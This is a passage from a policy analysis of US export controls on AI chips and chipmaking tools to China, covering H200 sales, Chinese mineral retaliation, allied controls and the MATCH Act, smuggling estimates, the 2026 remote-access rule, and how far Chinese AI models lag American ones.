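| None, and no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| Conservative: 26 percent of Nvidia's chips | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Baseline: 45 percent of Nvidia's chips | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Heavy sales by all American designers | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The fall from 31 to 4 looks dramatic partly because the starting figure is so high. The 31 covers only chips made in 2026, while IFP put the American lead in existing AI supercomputers at about five times. Smuggling at the 2024 rate would also reduce the 31 to between 11 and 12, even without any legal sales of Nvidia's B30A. Every sales scenario assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy at least as large a share of Nvidia's chips as they did before 2022.

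The two right-hand columns also have different implications for Nvidia. Refusing to sell to China costs the company little if chipmakers cannot expand output. But if they can, the conservative case implies that China would have provided 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and Khan's old warning would still partly apply. The argument from scarcity therefore answers the objection about lost revenue only while the shortage lasts.

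In December 2025, ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argued that more chip sales to China would pay for American research and make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to reach the scale they need to compete abroad. ITIF proposed banning all chip sales to organisations that threaten national security, including Chinese military companies. Other Chinese buyers would wait six or twelve months before ordering a new chip, so that American companies could buy it first. The proposal is close to Khan's position in 2021. But the waiting period would not eliminate scarcity, because older chips also take up production capacity.

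### What followed the H200 approval

According to ITIF, the US government banned sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025, reversed the ban in July and issued licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. Such reversals can themselves cost American firms sales because, as Khan pointed out in 2021, customers who fear delays or refusals may switch to foreign suppliers even if the government approves most sales.

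President Trump refused to allow exports of the B30A's generation of chips in November, then approved the H200 in December. Khan and his co-authors had estimated that the American lead in new computing power would be 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because Nvidia's newer chips, unlike the H200, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. The American lead grows if AI companies learn to use this feature widely.

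The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule allows more limited sales than they had modelled. It limits exports of each chip to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that their sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to one million chips, nearly all of them H200s. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that many would bring in about $27 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to sell at least $1 trillion of newer chips through 2027, so permission to sell the H200 matters much less to Nvidia's research budget than the older forecasts suggest.

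The same paper tests the scarcity argument, and the result depends on when Nvidia made the chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Its sales of the H200 and the closely related H100 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The paper found only weak public evidence that selling this stock to China would deprive American customers, though only private sales records could settle the question. Some American customers might still have wanted the chips at the Chinese price, since American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000 and the cost of renting an H200 had risen during 2025.

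The evidence of a shortage is strong for newly made H200s. Memory makers had sold their entire 2026 output, and TSMC said demand for its 3 nm production was three times what it could supply. An H200 needs six stacks of memory and Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could supply 75,000 B200s. In the worst case, where memory makers cannot produce any more, American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained, because the B200 is more than twice as powerful as the H200.

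The scarcity argument therefore works against selling new production but does little against sales from stock. To oppose those sales, opponents have to rely on the American lead in computing power, and the stock was large enough to matter. By the Institute for Progress (IFP)'s conversion rate, 700,000 H200s equal about 185,000 B300-equivalents, more than IFP expected all Chinese designers to make in 2026. In its paper, IFP also claims that a million H200s would provide about four times China's own output for the year. With the output figure from IFP's October model, the multiple is only about 1.6.

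Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia made about 250,000 new ones, then reportedly stopped in early March because Beijing had not approved the imports. It moved the capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers, which is direct evidence that chips for China and chips for American customers compete for production capacity. Later that month Huang said Chinese approvals had come through and production would restart. But Beijing had been steering companies towards Chinese chips, so the sales ITIF argues for depend on Beijing's permission as much as on Washington's.

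### Retaliation

China can add to the cost of lost sales by punishing American companies or withholding materials they need. In 2023 it banned products of the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure. ITIF reports that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips to China.

In 2021 Khan considered the gallium risk only moderate because most chips use silicon instead of gallium compounds, China supplied only about half of American gallium, and producers elsewhere could make more. He was more worried about rare earths, but noted that China had not substantially restricted exports in response to chip controls.

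That changed in 2023, when China placed controls on minerals used in chipmaking, including gallium. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, called the retaliation at that stage "limited" because Beijing was still approving export licences. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. It also began requiring export licences for several rare earths during the 2025 tariff dispute. Khan had identified the right materials but underestimated how willing Beijing would be to restrict them.

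One reply is that the chip controls will outlast China's leverage over mineral supplies, because other countries can open mines and refineries sooner than China can build commercial EUV machines. Khan's account of an earlier dispute partly supports this. After China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, and China's share of world mining fell from 97 to 71 percent by 2018. But mining is easier to establish elsewhere than processing. Khan also reported that more than ten years after the dispute began, which is as long as he expected China to need for EUV, China still processed virtually all of the world's rare earths, including those from American mines.

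## Allies, smuggling and remote access: government decisions and enforcement cases

No American company makes the lithography machines central to the chokepoint strategy, so the United States cannot withhold them without help from the Netherlands and Japan. American firms make etching, deposition and inspection tools, but an appendix to Khan's 2021 paper lists foreign competitors for most of them.

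After the United States imposed export controls alone in October 2022, Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warned that American chokepoints would weaken over time. According to CNAS's (2023) summary of her article, firms in countries without similar controls would have a strong commercial incentive to sell China what American firms no longer could.

### What Khan offered the allies

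Khan's proposed forum of seven chip-producing economies would have aligned their licensing policies and company blacklists as well as their lists of controlled machines. Even when two governments control the same machine, one can refuse licence applications that the other would approve. The American research money for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers was meant to gain their governments' support.

If the Dutch still refused, Khan would have relied on Japan, which he thought was more inclined to cooperate and had an earlier agreement with Washington on supercomputer exports. Japan and the United States could withhold other tools, but many of those work at several nodes, so officials would have to check which factory each machine was going to and refuse licences for those bound for advanced factories. Khan also noted that Washington or Berlin could restrict EUV machines without Dutch consent, because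 the machines contain a light source from ASML's American subsidiary and mirrors and lasers from German firms.

Khan was more reluctant to use the foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad, although it had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. He thought such rules were hard to enforce and an imposition on allies, and that they might lead foreign suppliers to stop using American parts, as some satellite makers had done. He favored reserving the rule for major security risks where cooperation had failed, or using the threat of it as a bargaining tool.

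### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

The Dutch had blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, but immersion machines were still on sale there when the United States imposed its own controls in 2022. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* judged that the American controls could have "backfired disastrously" if Dutch and Japanese firms had filled the gap. In late January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the controls, though some officials preferred to call this an "understanding".

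Japan's new rules took effect in July 2023 and required licences for 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules took effect in September and covered ASML's more capable immersion machines. A year later, the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, neither country's rules name China as a country of concern, and Japan has no equivalent of the American Entity List.

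A licence requirement stops a sale only if officials refuse the licence, so Khan had asked for a presumption of denial. In October 2025, most Chinese buyers could still order the NXT:1980, which can make 7 nm chips. IFP notes that it can also make advanced high-bandwidth memory.

Servicing is the other large gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies maintain machines already in Chinese factories, even models they can no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do the same. Khan predicted that China's existing factories might lose capacity as their machines broke down, but this depended on a ban on foreign repairs. The prediction hasn't been tested because the Dutch and Japanese never imposed one.

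Kilcrease returned to the subject in *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), after new evidence of Chinese progress. Her original warning, that Dutch and Japanese firms would take over the business American firms gave up, has proved about half right. This did not fully happen because the Dutch and Japanese governments joined the controls within four months. But their terms were narrower, and their firms kept sales and service contracts that the American rules would have forbidden.

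### The Cold War precedent

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue that CoCom's record is discouraging. The list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway.

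Khan drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history, concluding that the controls could have succeeded with stricter enforcement. He cited a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet Union had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 factories. The CIA thought that without Western technology, the Soviet lag of eight to nine years would have grown by another decade, and output of the more complex chips would have fallen by at least 90 percent.

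The two readings are compatible. Judging by the CIA's figures, a strict embargo would have done great damage, but CoCom's history suggests that allies will struggle to keep one strict for decades. Today's controls have an advantage because so few firms make the critical machines. But the American list has been growing in the way Lind and Mastanduno describe. In December 2024 alone, according to CSIS, Washington added 140 companies to the Entity List, extended the foreign direct product rule and restricted high-bandwidth memory.

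### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Republican and Democratic lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies a deadline to match American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the original timetable. Officials would have 60 days to identify the machines and factories to be covered, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the supplier countries, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the United States would impose the restrictions on foreign firms itself.

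The sponsors say the present arrangement penalises American toolmakers because their government is stricter. One sponsor said it "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

Congress has since weakened the bill. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the revised text still bars foreign firms from selling to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC for use in factories where Washington already bars American tools. Firms would need licences to service machines there, but officials would no longer have to follow a policy of refusing those licences. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a further version as a proposed amendment. It allows 90 days for the first list of machines and factories and requires a new list every year for five years.

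The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government objected on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also argues that the bill's breadth and its handling of diplomacy raise serious questions for relations with Europe.

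Khan's 2021 paper partly supports each side. He wanted the Dutch and Japanese to stop selling these machines, but expected to persuade them mainly with money and shared rules. A government that gives in to a threat may also enforce the resulting controls half-heartedly, which was CoCom's problem.

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. *The Washington Sun* reported that Congress was weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill.

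### How many chips smugglers move

Khan worried little about chipmaking tools being smuggled. In 2021 he knew of no case of anyone in China diverting one to a forbidden factory. The machines fill rooms and break easily, and the manufacturer's staff usually help install them. The 3,000 machines that reached the Soviet Union are a reason for more caution, although modern machines depend far more on their makers.

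AI chips are much easier to move. They are small and valuable, and any buyer with a data centre can use them. Most smugglers use a company in a third country, which buys the chips legally and then re-exports them to China.

The most widely used estimate of AI chip smuggling is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025). They estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

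Grunewald and Fist reached the new figure by simulating two smuggling routes many times with different inputs. On the first route, many small sellers each move a modest number of chips. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips in China, so Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. On the second route, one to ten cloud companies in Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a year and pass on 40 to 99 percent of them. The two gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route was in use, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

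The result depends heavily on how many chips each seller supplies. Seventy sellers would supply about 14,000 chips a year at the bottom of the range and 840,000 at the top. Grunewald and Fist also acknowledge that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed, and so probably understated its difficulties.

As supporting evidence, they found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, implying a stock of roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though some of the listings were probably fake. A Chinese start-up founder also guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s. This evidence makes large-scale smuggling likely, but it is too imprecise to tell whether the number of chips was 50,000 or 200,000.

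### From 140,000 chips to the American lead

IFP used the CNAS figure to estimate how smuggling would affect the American lead in new computing power. Without smuggling, it put that lead at 31 times for 2026. Tim Fist is an author of both papers, so IFP's result does not independently confirm the CNAS figure.

IFP treated the 140,000 smuggled chips as H100s, equivalent to 37,000 B300s. It estimated American production in 2024 at 923,000 B300-equivalents, so smugglers had taken about 4 percent. IFP assumed they would take the same share of 2026 production, or 276,000 of 6.89 million, which would raise China's total from 167,000 to 443,000. The American lead would then fall to 11.7 times, or to 11.2 times if chipmakers could not replace the smuggled chips.

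IFP's result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant share, which implies that smugglers would move more than seven times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2024. The second and third rows of the table apply IFP's arithmetic to two other assumptions.

| Smuggling in 2026 | B300-equivalents smuggled | China's total | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 167,000 | 31 times |
| Same computing power as in 2024 | 37,000 | 204,000 | 25 times |
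| Same number of chips as in 2024, but all B300s | 140,000 | 307,000 | 17 times |
| Same share of American production as in 2024 (IFP) | 276,000 | 443,000 | 11.7 times |

Under all of these assumptions, the United States keeps a large lead. But in IFP's scenario, China gets more computing power from smugglers than from all its chip designers combined. A strategy of keeping China short of AI chips would then depend more on customs officers and corporate compliance departments than on lithography.

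### Arrests, prosecutions and what they leave out

In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of misstating the final destination of $390 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that they and others had exported or tried to export.

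The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products, had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. An open investigation can't be counted towards a smuggling total. Cases like Megaspeed's are also hard to judge because a data centre in Southeast Asia could, at the time, legally buy advanced chips and rent them to Chinese customers, so a large order from a company with Chinese clients was not proof of smuggling.

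Court cases show that smuggling happens and that single orders can be very large, but not how much is smuggled in total, because nobody knows what fraction of shipments the authorities catch. The number of cases also depends on how hard officials look, so it could rise while smuggling falls. The sums listed in charges often include chips that never reached China.

A small number of prosecutions is weak evidence that smuggling is rare, because officials have had few resources to look for it. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had one officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS's enforcement budget in 2024 was about $55 million, less than the likely profits from three smuggling cases that journalists had uncovered.

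Officials could get better information from the chips themselves. Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China, for instance by timing its replies to a trusted server. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of controlled chips, and IFP cites the bill as an example of the enforcement its no-smuggling scenario would need. Such a system would give officials a count of missing chips, which seizures cannot, but it would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet.

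### Remote access

In 2021, Khan called cloud computing a "backdoor" because export law did not apply to a rented chip that never crossed a border. He proposed requiring a licence for large rentals if the customer would have needed one to import the chips. He left open which legal tool could do this.

The Commerce Department closed part of the gap five years later, when BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls chips according to their use, so it applies even though renting out a chip is not exporting it. A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country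 under an American arms embargo.

The rule, in force since 19 November, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

This is broader than Khan's proposal in one respect, because the rule applies to a Chinese company whatever it does with the computing power.

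One objection is that some business will be lost, because Chinese customers have been paying for data centres full of American chips. Data centres in the five added countries must now wait for licences that nearby American-owned competitors do not need, and those countries' governments may see this as favouritism. The delays could also drive customers to other suppliers, as Khan had warned.

Another objection is that the rule will push Chinese AI companies towards Huawei, though for now Huawei has too few chips to replace much of what they rent.

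Enforcement will also be difficult, because an operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. Khan pointed out in 2021 that a buyer could hide behind another company.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese AI models are nearly as good as American ones even after four years of restrictions on advanced chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from general benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI had found a wider gap in cybersecurity, where models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

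The evidence is against the critics' premise that the Chinese models owe little to American technology. Grunewald and Fist cite data showing that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that impressed the industry around the start of 2025, had used Nvidia H800s. These were legal to import until October 2023 and only 10 to 30 percent less powerful than the chips available elsewhere. DeepSeek's founder said that the bans on chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

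Defenders of the controls also point to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation can save a company much of the computing power its rival used for experiments, and chip controls do nothing to stop it.

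These replies defend the theory behind the controls but somewhat weaken the case for the policy. If smuggled and rented chips explain the small gap, the controls have not kept China short of computing power in practice. Legal H800 sales were a failure of the rules themselves, because Washington had set the threshold too high to cover the chip. The gap in model quality is also an incomplete measure of the controls' effect, because a country with few chips can concentrate them on training one excellent model and still lack the capacity to run it for many users or to try many research ideas.

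The remote-access rule should provide a better test. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. Such a company would be at least six months further behind just before each release, even if every new model matched the American ones when it came out. If regulators enforce the rule and Chinese developers still stay within three months of American ones, rented chips will no longer explain their progress, though smuggling and distillation still could.
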